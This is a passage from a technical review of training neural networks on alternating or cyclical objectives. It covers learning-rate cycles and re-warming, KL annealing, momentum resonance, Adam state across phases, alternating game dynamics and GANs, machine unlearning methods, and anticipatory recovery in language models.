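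The limits come from a short test run in which the learning rate rises steadily. The lower limit, h_min, is the rate at which accuracy starts to improve, and the upper limit, h_max, is the rate at which accuracy starts to fluctuate or fall. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with a cyclical rate reached 81.4% accuracy in 25,000 steps, compared with 70,000 steps for the standard settings. Gains on the larger ImageNet dataset were smaller (58.4% against 58.0% for one network, 64.4% against 63.0% for another). With the Adam optimiser, the cyclical rate gave a slightly worse final result than the fixed one.

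Smith also ran a control in which the learning rate only fell. It reached 78.5% accuracy, which he took as evidence that raising the rate matters too. But the control is weak because its rate stopped falling at 0.001, while the cyclical run lowered its limits in stages and finished below 0.00005. Accuracy climbs most when the rate drops, so the lower final rate could explain much of the gap.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, let the rate fall along a cosine curve and then jump straight back up:

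h(t) = h_min + ½(h_max − h_min)·(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the time since the last jump and T is the length of the cycle, which can double each time. The jumps are called warm restarts because the weights carry over and only the learning rate starts again. Restarts with doubling cycles reached good error rates two to four times faster than the standard schedule. The evidence on final error is mixed. On CIFAR-10, a single cosine decay over 200 epochs with no restart gave 3.86% error, compared with 4.03% for the best schedule with restarts and 4.13% for the standard schedule. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, restarts lowered the error from 19.98% to 19.58%.

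### A fixed minimum with a changing step

Both papers report that performance often gets worse for a while when the learning rate goes up. This can be explained with a quadratic loss (a/2)(w − m)², where w is the parameter and m is the optimum. Without noise, varying the learning rate h changes only how fast w approaches m (as long as h·a stays below 2), so there is no limit cycle. If each gradient has random noise of variance σ², as happens when a step uses only a few examples, then at a small constant h, w jitters around m with an average excess loss of about hσ²/4. Raising the rate therefore raises the loss, and lowering the rate reduces it again, while m does not move. If training alternated between conflicting objectives, w would keep moving between their optima even without noise.

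A real network has many minima, and a high learning rate can move it from one to another. Loshchilov and Hutter saved three copies of a network from a single run, each taken just before a restart, and averaged their predictions, which reduced error on CIFAR-10 from 4.03% to 3.51%. Averaging helps only if the copies make different mistakes, so the cycles must have ended at networks that differed in what they got wrong.

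When the learning rate varies, a developer who alternates between objectives should compare phases by the sum of their learning rates rather than by their number of steps. For small steps, a phase shrinks the distance to its objective's optimum by a factor of about exp(−a·Σh), where a is the objective's curvature and Σh is the sum of the learning rates over the phase, so one step at 0.1 counts as much as ten at 0.01. If the high part of the learning-rate cycle always falls in the same phase, that phase's objective gets more weight than its share of the steps.

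### Raising the rate again in continued pretraining

Developers of language models often change the training data and raise the learning rate at the same time. Pretraining normally ends at a rate too low for the model to learn much from a new body of text, so continued pretraining begins by raising it, which is called *re-warming*.

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, measured the effect on models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters that switched from general web text to a more specialised collection. They fitted the loss at every step with the formula

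L = L₀ + A·S^(−α) − C₁D₁ − C₂D₂ + B·[1 − (1 + E·S′)^(−β)]

S is the sum of all the learning rates since pretraining began, and S′ is the sum since the switch. D₁ and D₂ measure how much the rate has come down before and after the switch, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. Everything before the last term is the loss the model would have had if the data had not changed. The last term is the effect of the new data, which mostly raises the loss on the old validation set. It depends on S′, so a higher re-warmed rate speeds up both learning on the new text and forgetting of the old. At a constant learning rate, this term followed nearly the same curve no matter when in pretraining the switch came. Wang and colleagues switched only once per run, so the formula may not hold for later switches.

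After short pretraining, or with similar new data, the loss on the old data could rise at first and later fall below its starting value. When a well-trained model switched to very different data, its loss on the old data never returned to its starting value, however long it trained.

*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tests how much forgetting comes from re-warming the learning rate. It compares repeated cosine cycles, which re-warm for every new dataset, with an "infinite" schedule that drops to a moderate rate and stays there. To get a finished model with the infinite schedule, a developer lowers the rate to its minimum in a side branch, then continues the main run from the checkpoint before the branch. An image model trained on ImageNet, then on pictures of places, then on satellite images kept 33.4% accuracy on ImageNet with cosine cycles and 36.4% with the infinite schedule. A language model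 of 570 million parameters that moved from web text to code averaged 38.6% accuracy on general benchmarks with cosine cycles and 40.1% with the infinite schedule. Mixing in 50% old data raised both averages to between 46% and 47%, so replay added about seven points, while the schedule alone added about one and a half. With the infinite schedule, the language model also learned code slightly less well at the setting that caused the least forgetting.

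Even with replay, the learning rate matters. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. When this stage included replayed pretraining data, the model's score on the MATH-500 test fell from 79.7 to 78.8 at a learning rate of 0.00001, and to 74.3 at 0.00003.

The low learning rate at the end of pretraining may make later forgetting worse. The same change in the parameters does more damage in a sharper minimum (one with higher curvature), and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that the final decay makes minima sharper. When the experimenters fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM at a fixed high rate, forgetting jumped at exactly the point in pretraining where the decay began. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a higher peak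 rate in pretraining gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting later, even when it made the pretraining loss worse.

For this reason, several groups now recommend continuing from a checkpoint saved before the decay. Wang and colleagues ask developers of open models to publish one. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that introducing the target data in the last part of pretraining was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning, and suggests that the uninterrupted learning rate and optimiser state are the likely reason. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a benefit from omitting the decay in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. *Thomson* (2026), a recipe for large continued-pretraining runs, holds the rate steady until the last 20% of training, then lowers it.

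Re-warming the learning rate does not always make training unstable. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), a 150-million-parameter model with fixed-length weight vectors returned directly to a high rate and training stayed stable. However, the experiment tracked the loss and gradient size during training, which does not show whether the model forgot what it had learned earlier.

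An alternating schedule that lowers the learning rate at the end of each phase would have to raise it again in every cycle. On this evidence, it is safer to keep a moderate constant rate across phases and decay it once, at the end of training.

### Switching a penalty on and off

A schedule can also vary the weight of a penalty, which changes the objective as well as the step. The best-known case comes from variational autoencoders (VAEs) for text. In a VAE, an encoder network turns a sentence x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a short vector z, called the latent code, and a decoder network reconstructs the sentence from a sample of z. The loss is

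reconstruction error + β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The penalty keeps the codes close to p(z), so that a sample from p(z) will decode into a sensible new sentence. The proper objective has β = 1.

Training with the full KL penalty from the start often fails. A text decoder predicts each word from the earlier words and the latent code z, and a strong decoder can predict quite well from the earlier words alone. *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (Fu, Li et al., 2019) attributes the failure to timing. Early in training the codes are close to noise, and the penalty pushes them further towards noise, so the decoder learns to ignore them. Once z no longer helps reconstruction, the penalty is lowest when z carries no information. The KL term then falls to nearly zero, a problem known as KL vanishing.

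The standard remedy was to raise β from 0 to 1 once, early in training. Fu and colleagues repeat the rise, by default over four cycles that span training. In the first half of each cycle, β climbs linearly from 0 to 1, and in the second half it stays at 1. While β is low, the encoder can put information into z. The decoder then learns to use codes that earlier cycles have made informative.

In a model of telephone conversations, raising the KL weight in four cycles instead of once increased the KL term from 0.27 to 4.10 and reduced the reconstruction perplexity (lower is better) from 36.2 to 29.8. The model trained with a single rise answered a remark about choosing a college with variations on "i'm not sure", while the cyclical model's answers were more varied. On Yelp reviews, a classifier also performed better with codes from the cyclical schedule.

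The gain on the total loss was much smaller. Fu and colleagues also varied the learning rate cyclically, and tested the two changes separately on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text:

| β | Learning rate | KL term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rise | Constant | 0.858 | 102.78 |
| Cyclical | Constant | 1.457 | 102.76 |
| One rise | Cyclical | 0.748 | 102.49 |
| Cyclical | Cyclical | 1.897 | 102.51 |

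They credit the improvement to the cyclical β, which is right for the KL term, but the total loss depends almost entirely on the learning rate. So the cyclical penalty hardly changed the total loss, but led training to a solution that uses the latent code, out of several with nearly equal loss.

Simply weakening the penalty did not work as well. Capping β at 0.5 raised the KL term to 9.6, but it also raised the total loss to 107.0.

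All these runs ended with a long phase at β = 1, but they ended in different places. In the two-quadratic model, a long last phase removes the effect of earlier phases. A neural network has many separate minima, so an earlier phase can determine which one the last phase settles into. The same reasoning may apply to other regularisers. Smith (2022), in *General Cyclical Training of Neural Networks*, reports better test accuracy from a weight-decay penalty that rises and falls.

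### Momentum turns training into an oscillator

In the linear problems with a shared solution, small gradient steps always converged, whatever the order of the tasks. But *Resonance in Weight Space* (Banman, Peet-Pare and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with momentum can diverge even when every phase has the same minimum and would converge if it ran alone.

Gradient descent with momentum keeps a velocity v. At each step it replaces v with μv − h·g and then adds v to the parameters. The constant μ, often 0.9 or more, sets how much of the old velocity survives. Let e be the distance from the shared minimum and B_k the curvature at step k, so that the gradient is B_k·e_k. Then

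e_{k+1} − e_k = μ(e_k − e_{k−1}) − h·B_k·e_k

Subtracting e_k − e_{k−1} from both sides, dividing by h and collecting the terms gives

(e_{k+1} − 2e_k + e_{k−1})/h + [(1 − μ)/√h]·(e_k − e_{k−1})/√h + B_k·e_k = 0

If each step counts as √h units of time, the first term is an acceleration and (e_k − e_{k−1})/√h is a velocity. For small h, training therefore approximately follows

e″ + [(1 − μ)/√h]·e′ + B(t)·e = 0

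This is the equation of a mass on a spring with stiffness B(t) and friction (1 − μ)/√h. In linear regression, B is twice the average of xxᵀ over the current inputs x, so it changes when the inputs change, even if the correct answer for every input stays the same.

A weight on a spring can gain energy if the spring's stiffness varies, being stiff while the weight moves inwards and soft while it moves outwards. The weight reaches the centre at high speed because the spring is stiff, then travels further out than it started because the spring is now soft. If the stiffness keeps changing in time with the motion, the oscillation grows with each cycle. Physicists call this *parametric resonance*.

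A one-parameter example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two losses both have their minimum at zero, with curvatures 9 and 1, and h = 0.01. A quarter of an oscillation then takes about 5 steps on the first loss and 16 on the second. Without friction, a quarter-oscillation on the first loss followed by one on the second would multiply the amplitude by √(9/1) = 3. With μ = 0.95, friction over these roughly twenty steps multiplies the amplitude by about 0.6, so the net growth should be a factor of about 1.8. The table gives exact long-run factors for the discrete steps.

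| Momentum μ | Steps on L₁, L₂ | Factor on the error per 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1, 3 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 5, 15 | 1.85 |
| 0.95 | 10, 30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 5, 15 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 5, 15 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 5, 15 | 0.54 |

The step allocation is one to three in every row. At μ = 0.95, training diverges at intermediate phase lengths but converges when the phases are much shorter or twice as long. The step size does not cause the divergence, since h·a is at most 0.09.

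Friction is (1 − μ)/√h, so lowering either the momentum μ or the step size h makes resonance less likely. Cutting h to 0.001 makes each oscillation take about three times as many steps, so the two quarter-oscillations last 66 steps in total. Friction over that many steps outweighs the threefold gain, even with μ = 0.95 and the worst possible timing.

The same comparison limits how long a resonant cycle can be. As long as the parameter oscillates in both phases, one cycle multiplies the amplitude by at most about the square root of the ratio of the curvatures, while friction multiplies it by √μ at every step. With μ = 0.9 and a period of 100 steps, friction leaves 0.5% of the amplitude, so the curvatures would have to differ by a factor of nearly 40,000 for the oscillation to grow. Divergence is therefore mainly a risk for schedules that switch every few steps or every few dozen steps.

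For any number of parameters, Banman and colleagues use a standard test from the theory of periodic equations. Because the equation is linear, one full period multiplies the vector of positions and velocities by a fixed matrix. The error grows exponentially if ρ, the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, is above 1, and dies out if ρ is below 1. They argue that if the continuous equation diverges, the real training steps do too, and they rely on experiments for the case where it converges.

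Their first experiment was a linear regression with two weights, in which the average input rose and fell as a sine wave. They tried many combinations of frequency and momentum, and the runs diverged almost exactly where ρ was above 1. They then dropped the assumptions of the theory in turn:

- When the average input wandered randomly but kept the same dominant frequency, the regions of divergence stayed nearly the same.
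- When it jumped back and forth between two values, as in an alternating schedule, resonance persisted. Noisier gradients weakened it.
- When it jumped to a new random value every T steps, short intervals caused extreme divergence, with distances from the solution of up to about 10¹⁹. More input dimensions made the problem worse.
- A small neural network did not diverge, but intervals between about 5 and 40 steps gave a much higher final loss. On this problem a loss above 0.3 meant a very poor fit, and one below 0.05 a good one.
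- Adam did not diverge either. Some intervals still left it further from the solution, and more so at higher momentum.

Reducing the momentum from 0.95 to 0.85 removed the resonance in the regression and neural-network tests that included this change. All the data were synthetic, so the experiments don't show how often real training data change at a frequency that causes resonance.

### What Adam carries from phase to phase

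Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. The first moment m averages recent gradients, and the second moment v averages their squares. The update is roughly −h·m/√v, where h is the learning rate. With the usual settings, m covers about the last 10 steps and v about the last 1,000, so after a switch between objectives, v reflects the previous objective for much longer than m does.

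If the new objective has much larger gradients, m catches up before v, and the steps become too large. The usual settings imply that they peak at about 6.6 times their normal size, twelve steps after the switch. For reinforcement learning, *Adam on Local Time* (2024) proposes resetting Adam's step counter, but not m or v, at each change of objective. Adam uses this counter to correct m and v for having started at zero, and resetting it caps the oversized steps. If the gradients have not grown, the reset temporarily makes the steps smaller.

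The opposite case is more worrying for an alternating schedule. If one objective's gradients are ten times smaller than the other's, v stays large during that objective's phase, so its steps stay small. With phases much shorter than 1,000 steps, v never adjusts, and the objective with large gradients can dominate even if both get the same number of steps. Resetting v at each switch would give both objectives steps of normal size.

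Alternation can also raise v on its own, because Adam squares each objective's gradient separately, before opposing gradients can partly cancel as they do in a mixed batch. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) reports a version of this in small networks that compressed two noisy signals into a two-number code. The loss gave one signal more weight throughout. Some networks trained on batches that mixed examples where the first signal was clear with examples where the second was clear, and others trained on batches that each contained only one kind. Both groups reached about the same accuracy. The experimenters then shifted priority to the signal that had been given less weight for ten updates, and the networks trained on mixed batches moved nearly twice as far towards it (0.29 against 0.16 on an index of relative accuracy). Resetting Adam reduced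 the gap between the groups from 0.13 to 0.02.

To find out which average was responsible, they compared the networks trained on alternating batches with a reference group that had always seen the favored signal clearly. The reference networks adapted faster. Swapping the first moments between the groups made little difference, but swapping the second moments reversed which group adapted faster. After 500 updates the two groups had reached the same relative accuracy, so the second moment matters most when phases are short.

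Whether a developer should reset the optimizer's stored m and v depends on the goal. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that resetting v helped a game-playing agent considerably, resetting m alone did not, and resetting both worked best. *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions* (2024) argues for keeping v, and blends the stored values from earlier tasks into the current ones. A large v means small steps on parameters that previously had large gradients, which slows new learning but can protect old learning.

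The first moment fades so quickly that resetting it at the switch might seem pointless, and measurements by Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) in *A Step Towards Forgetting* support this. They trained language models for 600 updates to classify the sentiment of sentences, then for 128 to classify news by topic, and carried Adam's state across. In all 18 runs, the models became less likely to produce any of the old answers. When the choice was restricted to those answers, though, the models often still picked the correct one. Three runs of Pythia ended with zero accuracy on the old task but picked correctly 63% to 81% of the time under this restriction.

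To find the cause, Ruscio and colleagues split each update into a part from the current gradient and a part from stored gradients. In all 13 runs they analysed, the stored gradients pushed probability away from the old answers and the current gradients pushed it back, when summed over training. The harm came mainly from new-task gradients that were at least five steps old. By a first-order estimate, these added 5.2 to the old-task loss in one Pythia run, while momentum left over from the old task added 0.02.

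Resetting the momentum partway through the new task reduced forgetting. After 32 more updates, the old-task loss was lower than without the reset in all six Adam runs tested, by 0.13 on average for Pythia. But some of this reduction came from slower learning on the new task. When Ruscio and colleagues compared Pythia runs at the same new-task loss, the advantage shrank to 0.03 at an early point and vanished at a later one.

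## Directly opposed objectives: adversarial games and unlearning

Objectives conflict most sharply when one is the exact opposite of the other. The simplest example is a two-player game in which one player adjusts x to make the product xy small and the other adjusts y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

Suppose both players take gradient steps of size h at the same moment, downhill for x and uphill for y:

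x′ = x − h·y

y′ = y + h·x

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

The players therefore spiral away from the equilibrium wherever they start. With h = 0.1, they are 145 times as far from it after 1,000 rounds as they were at the start. A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't stop it.

If the players take turns, the second one responds to the new value of x, so that y′ = y + h·x′. Substituting the first update into the second gives

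x′² + y′² − h·x′y′ = x² + y² − h·xy

This quantity never changes. For h below 2, its level curves are ellipses around the equilibrium, so the players neither converge to the equilibrium nor diverge from it. With h = 1, a run that starts at (1, 0) passes through (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), then returns to (1, 0) on the sixth round. Six rounds of simultaneous updates would instead take it eight times as far from the equilibrium as it started.

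*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves this for games where players have any number of parameters and the payoff is linear in each player's parameters. The path in these games doesn't always close, but almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. With infinitely small steps, the players would circle the equilibrium. A simultaneous step follows the tangent and lands outside the circle, and these errors build up. Alternating steps amount to the leapfrog method, which physicists use to compute orbits because it preserves volume and nearly preserves energy.

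The average position does converge. In every round y changes by h·x′, so the average of x over T rounds is (y_T − y₀)/(hT), which goes to zero because y stays bounded. The same argument works for the average of y. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a 1/T rate for games with an interior equilibrium. With simultaneous steps, the average does not converge, because the distance from the equilibrium grows exponentially.

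Unlike the limit cycle of the two-quadratic model, this loop's size depends on where the run starts, so a run that starts twice as far out stays twice as far out. At h = 0.1, one trip around the loop takes about 63 cycles of the schedule instead of one. While y is fixed, the gradient for x is constant, so K steps in a row equal a single step of size hK. With h = 0.1, a run with phases of 19 steps keeps circling, but with phases of 21 steps its distance from the center nearly doubles every cycle. A long phase has no optimum to stop at, because no x is best for a fixed nonzero y.

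### What makes the players converge

One remedy is to damp the motion with negative momentum, which makes each of a player's steps partly reverse its previous one. In *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) compared momentum values for simultaneous and alternating steps. Simultaneous steps diverged at every value they examined. Alternating steps converge if one player has a momentum of −0.5 and the other has none. In the long run, the squared distance to the equilibrium then falls by about 24% a round with h = 1, but only by about 0.2% with h = 0.1. Positive momentum, the usual choice in training, made alternating steps diverge in their experiments, and they conjectured, but did not prove, that it always does. According to *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025), theirs was still the only known theory of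 alternating steps with this kind of momentum.

The other remedy is curvature. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the payoff x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2 as an illustration. The squared terms give each player a reason to stay near zero. Simultaneous steps now converge if h is below about 0.02, and at the best step size they need about 930 rounds to reduce the distance from equilibrium to 1% of its starting value. Alternating steps with h = 0.05 need about 90.

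Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap is general. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature or coupling in the game to the smallest curvature. Near the equilibrium, the number of rounds needed is proportional to κ² for simultaneous steps and to κ for alternating steps. Simultaneous steps must be tiny because the coupling between the players makes them rotate, whereas alternating steps can be larger despite the rotation. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) extends the comparison to any starting point and introduces a variant, Alex-GDA, that takes each gradient at an extrapolated point and converges even when the objective is xy.

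### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator produces artificial examples, such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Developers usually train the two in turn, often with several discriminator steps for each generator step.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) reduces GAN training to one parameter per network. The real data are all 0, the generator's parameter is the single number it outputs, and the discriminator's is the slope of a line through the origin. Near the equilibrium, this behaves like the game xy. Simultaneous steps are unstable at every learning rate, and alternating steps circled the equilibrium with no sign of convergence.

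A penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope towards 0 adds the missing curvature, and training then converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rate is small. WGAN-GP, a popular version of the penalty, pushes the slope towards 1 instead, and *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a review, reports that it does not converge on this example.

The theory doesn't cover full-sized GANs, because their losses are not convex for one player and concave for the other, but some of its predictions still hold. Zhang and colleagues found that alternating updates sped up GAN training considerably. Gidel and colleagues got better images on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST when they used negative momentum for the discriminator and a momentum of 0.5 for the generator. But they suggest that negative momentum helped by slowing the discriminator down, so the experiment is weak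 evidence for the damping explanation.

### The same conflict with shared parameters

In a game, each player has its own parameters. Both gradients are zero at the equilibrium, so training that reaches it can stay there. Conflicting objectives that share all their parameters generally have no point where both gradients are zero. This is why curvature leads to convergence in the game but only to a limit cycle in the two-quadratic model.

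The advantage of alternating over simultaneous steps doesn't carry over either. With shared parameters, the counterpart of a simultaneous step is a step of mixed training, which is zero if the losses are exact opposites with equal weights. Alternation does move the parameters, but they can't circle, because both phases move them along the same path in opposite directions. Take the loss w²/2 with h = 0.1. A downhill step multiplies w by 0.9 and an uphill step multiplies it by 1.1, so the allocation of steps between the phases alone determines whether w shrinks or grows. With ten steps of each, w shrinks by about 10% per cycle, while with ten uphill steps and nine downhill it grows without limit.

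With shared parameters, lowering the step size shrinks the swing, provided the downhill pull is stronger overall. In the game xy with alternating steps, it only slows the circling. Averaging applies more broadly. In the symmetric two-quadratic example, the average over one cycle is exactly the mixed solution.

Machine unlearning is a practical case of near-opposite objectives on shared parameters. The developer wants to remove what a trained network learned from some examples, the *forget set*, and keep what it learned from the rest, the *retain set*. A user may have asked for their data to be deleted, or some examples may have been mislabeled. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would achieve this, but takes too much compute for a large model. Many methods instead raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.

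The formulas for two quadratic losses also cover unlearning if the forget loss has negative curvature. Suppose the retain set's optimum is at 0 and the forget set's is at 1, with curvatures of equal size and h = 0.1. With ten retain steps and five forget steps per cycle, the parameter settles into a limit cycle between −0.49 and −1.39. With twelve forget steps, it diverges. A long retain phase at the end would return the parameter to 0 and undo the unlearning. Unlearning by alternation therefore relies on the network having other parameter values that fit the retain set but do badly on the forget set.

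### SCRUB

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, built such a schedule, called SCRUB. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. For each example x, let d(x) be the KL divergence between the teacher's predicted probabilities and the student's. The combined objective is to minimise

α·(average d on the retain set) + γ·(ordinary loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

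Kurmanji and colleagues found this hard to minimise directly because the loss oscillated. SCRUB therefore splits it into phases:

1. Run one pass over the forget set, taking steps that increase d.
2. Run one pass over the retain set, taking steps that decrease the first two terms.
3. Repeat for a set number of cycles, then finish with retain passes only if the schedule has any left.

They compare this technique to the tricks used for GANs. It did not remove the oscillation, and they call lowering the learning rate during the run "crucial" for controlling it.

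The schedules are short and very uneven. To remove one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet, a standard image network, SCRUB used two forget passes and three retain passes. With the batch sizes used, a forget pass takes about 8 steps and a retain pass about 280. No experiment in the paper's list of settings has more than ten forget passes, so the results don't show what many more cycles would do.

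Kurmanji and colleagues also varied the schedule on a small, five-class version of CIFAR-10. Forget passes alone raised the error on both the forget set and the retain set. With too few forget passes, continued retain training lowered the forget-set error again. With equal numbers of forget and retain passes and no closing retain phase, a longer run never reached a good balance between the two errors. The full schedule gave high error on the forget set and low error on the retain set.

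In one test of SCRUB, the labels of 50 examples from each of two classes were swapped before training, and each method then had to unlearn the 100 mislabelled examples. The ResNet's test error on those two classes was 56% before unlearning and 19% after SCRUB, compared with 24% for retraining from scratch. NegGrad+, a joint method that descends on the retain set and ascends on the forget set in one weighted loss, reduced the error only to 47.5%. When the task was to forget a whole CIFAR-100 class, SCRUB reached 100% error on that class and 0.8% on the retain set, while NegGrad+ reached 49.5% and 6.9%. SCRUB also uses a different loss from NegGrad+, so alternation may not explain all of the difference.

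Making a model forget as much as possible can be a mistake when the aim is privacy, because an unusually high error on an example reveals that someone had it removed. SCRUB+R saves a checkpoint after every cycle and goes back to the one whose forget-set error is closest to the error on similar unseen data. In a test with 100 forgotten examples, an attacker could tell forgotten from unseen examples with 78% accuracy after SCRUB and 59% after SCRUB+R, compared with 50% for guessing.

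### Optimisers and language models

*DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025) reports that gradients were much larger and more variable on the forget set than on the retain set during unlearning on CIFAR-10. The cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients was close to zero, so objectives that look like opposites can be almost independent from one step to the next.

To fix this, they give each phase its own optimiser, so that neither uses the other's running averages. They prove that separate momentum lowers the worst-case variance of the parameters, assuming the two gradients are uncorrelated. On SFRon, a method that alternates between forgetting and retaining in 1,500 short cycles, separate optimisers cut the average standard deviation across different forget sets from 2.33 to 0.66 percentage points. With Adam in both phases, separating only the first moment or only the second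 did not help, while separating both halved the variation. For SCRUB, separate optimisers cut the average gap to a retrained network from 2.33 to 0.88 points.

For language models, *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) describes a joint update as common practice, with ascent on forget data and descent on retain data in the same step. Zhong and colleagues compared joint and alternating updates directly. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on TOFU, a set of invented facts, then removed part of the set with an unlearning method called IDK+AP. Higher scores are better in both columns of each pair:

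| Update | Capability, forgetting (1% removed) | Capability, forgetting (5%) | Capability, forgetting (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.440, 0.572 | 0.480, 0.511 | 0.461, 0.600 |
| Alternating, shared optimiser | 0.418, 0.575 | 0.435, 0.657 | 0.459, 0.662 |
| Alternating, separate optimisers | 0.422, 0.704 | 0.463, 0.697 | 0.442, 0.719 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that alternation can improve unlearning. Forgetting improved in all three cases, but capability fell every time, and with 1% removed the average of the two scores fell too. Only in the 10% case did forgetting improve with almost no loss of capability. Much of the difference could therefore come from a change in the balance between the objectives, which a joint method can also make by changing the weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which increasing the weight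 on the retain loss at first improved both forgetting and usefulness, but increasing it further reduced forgetting.

Leaving out the retain objective altogether is much worse. *FIT to Forget* (2026) put Llama-2-7b-chat through 300 successive unlearning requests. The reference model scored 47 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 27 on the arithmetic test GSM8K. With gradient ascent alone, the model ended at 27 on MMLU, close to guessing, and could no longer solve any GSM8K problems. With descent on retain data added, it scored 41 on MMLU and 20 on GSM8K.

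A retain phase can also undo the forgetting, much as later fine-tuning can undo safety training. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) avoids this by making forgetting a constraint. Its method first changes the model enough to meet the forgetting requirements, then moves its behavior back towards the original model's while still meeting those requirements. In a test of stopping Llama2-7B from reproducing copyrighted text, the method gave the least overlap with the protected text and the highest MMLU score of the unlearning methods compared.

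## What many repetitions of a cycle do to a network

In a linear model, every cycle acts on the remaining error in exactly the same way. In a deep network, each phase changes the gradients that later phases produce, so repetition can change how fast the network forgets and relearns an objective. Experiments show changes in both directions. Language models trained repeatedly on a sequence of news articles forgot less with each pass, and even began to recover an article before training returned to it. Agents that cycled through Atari games learned each game less well on later visits.

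### Recovery before an article returns

Yang and colleagues ran the news-article experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The articles came from a collection outside Pythia's pretraining data. The researchers took ten plain gradient steps on the opening of each article in turn, and made five passes through the articles in the same order. After each article, they measured the loss on all of them.

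With 100 articles and the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the first article rose throughout the first pass. In the second pass, it peaked around article 60 and then fell. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since last training on it. The other articles followed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues named this effect *anticipatory recovery*. It's surprising because no two articles appeared in the same input, and their contents had no systematic overlap. When they shuffled the order in every pass, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

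To measure the effect, take three losses, each averaged over the articles: ℓ_after, just after an article's turn; ℓ_max, the highest value before its next turn; and ℓ_before, just before that next turn. The recovery score is

(ℓ_max − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_after)

It is 0 if the loss climbs until the article returns, and 1 if the model has already undone all its forgetting by then.

Larger models had higher scores, with a sharp jump between 160 and 410 million parameters. Models trained from random weights also recovered, though less than pretrained ones, and only if they were big enough. In variants of the 1-billion-parameter design, noticeable recovery needed a width of at least 512 and at least 8 transformer blocks (the original has a width of 2,048 and 16 blocks). More steps per article, shorter articles and the Adam optimiser all strengthened the effect, while freezing the early blocks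 weakened it. With one step per article, models did not recover at the standard learning rate and recovered a little at ten times that rate. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model must closely fit each article before moving to the next. The effect persisted with 200 articles in a cycle, and it also appeared in image models.

A fixed order gave a lower *online loss*, which is the loss on each article just before the model trains on it. The table shows averages over passes two to five, with 100 articles.

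| Model size | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410M | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1B | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4B | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8B | 1.34 | 1.79 |

This measure suits a system that must perform each task at the moment it comes up. It also favors the fixed order, because it samples each article's loss when anticipatory recovery has had the most time to work. It doesn't show that a fixed order produces a better final model, and evidence from pretraining suggests that order matters little to the final model. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), shuffling the blocks of a repeated text collection in every pass hardly changed the loss on unseen text. But repeating each block many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

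### How training arranges the articles in a ring

The same rise and fall occurs in the linear example with 128 evenly spaced solution lines. The loss on the first task peaks about half a cycle after that task's turn, then drops below 0.001 by the end of the cycle, because the last lines lie close to the first. The tasks in that example were arranged in a circle from the start, but the news articles came in random order, so training had to make neighbours in the sequence similar.

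Yang and colleagues found signs of this in the weights. They plotted the last-layer weights of the 1-billion-parameter model along the three directions in which these weights varied most during training. The path was a helix that made one turn per pass and gradually converged. Shortly before an article came up again, the weights were therefore moving back towards where they had been when the model last trained on it. Training on an article helped the model with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after, so the model has not learned the order as such.

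A toy model shows how such a ring can form. Each article i is a fixed random vector x_i. The model has a slow part, a matrix P that maps x_i to a point p_i = Px_i, and a fast part, a vector w. In the simplest version, the loss on article i is

½‖p_i − w‖²

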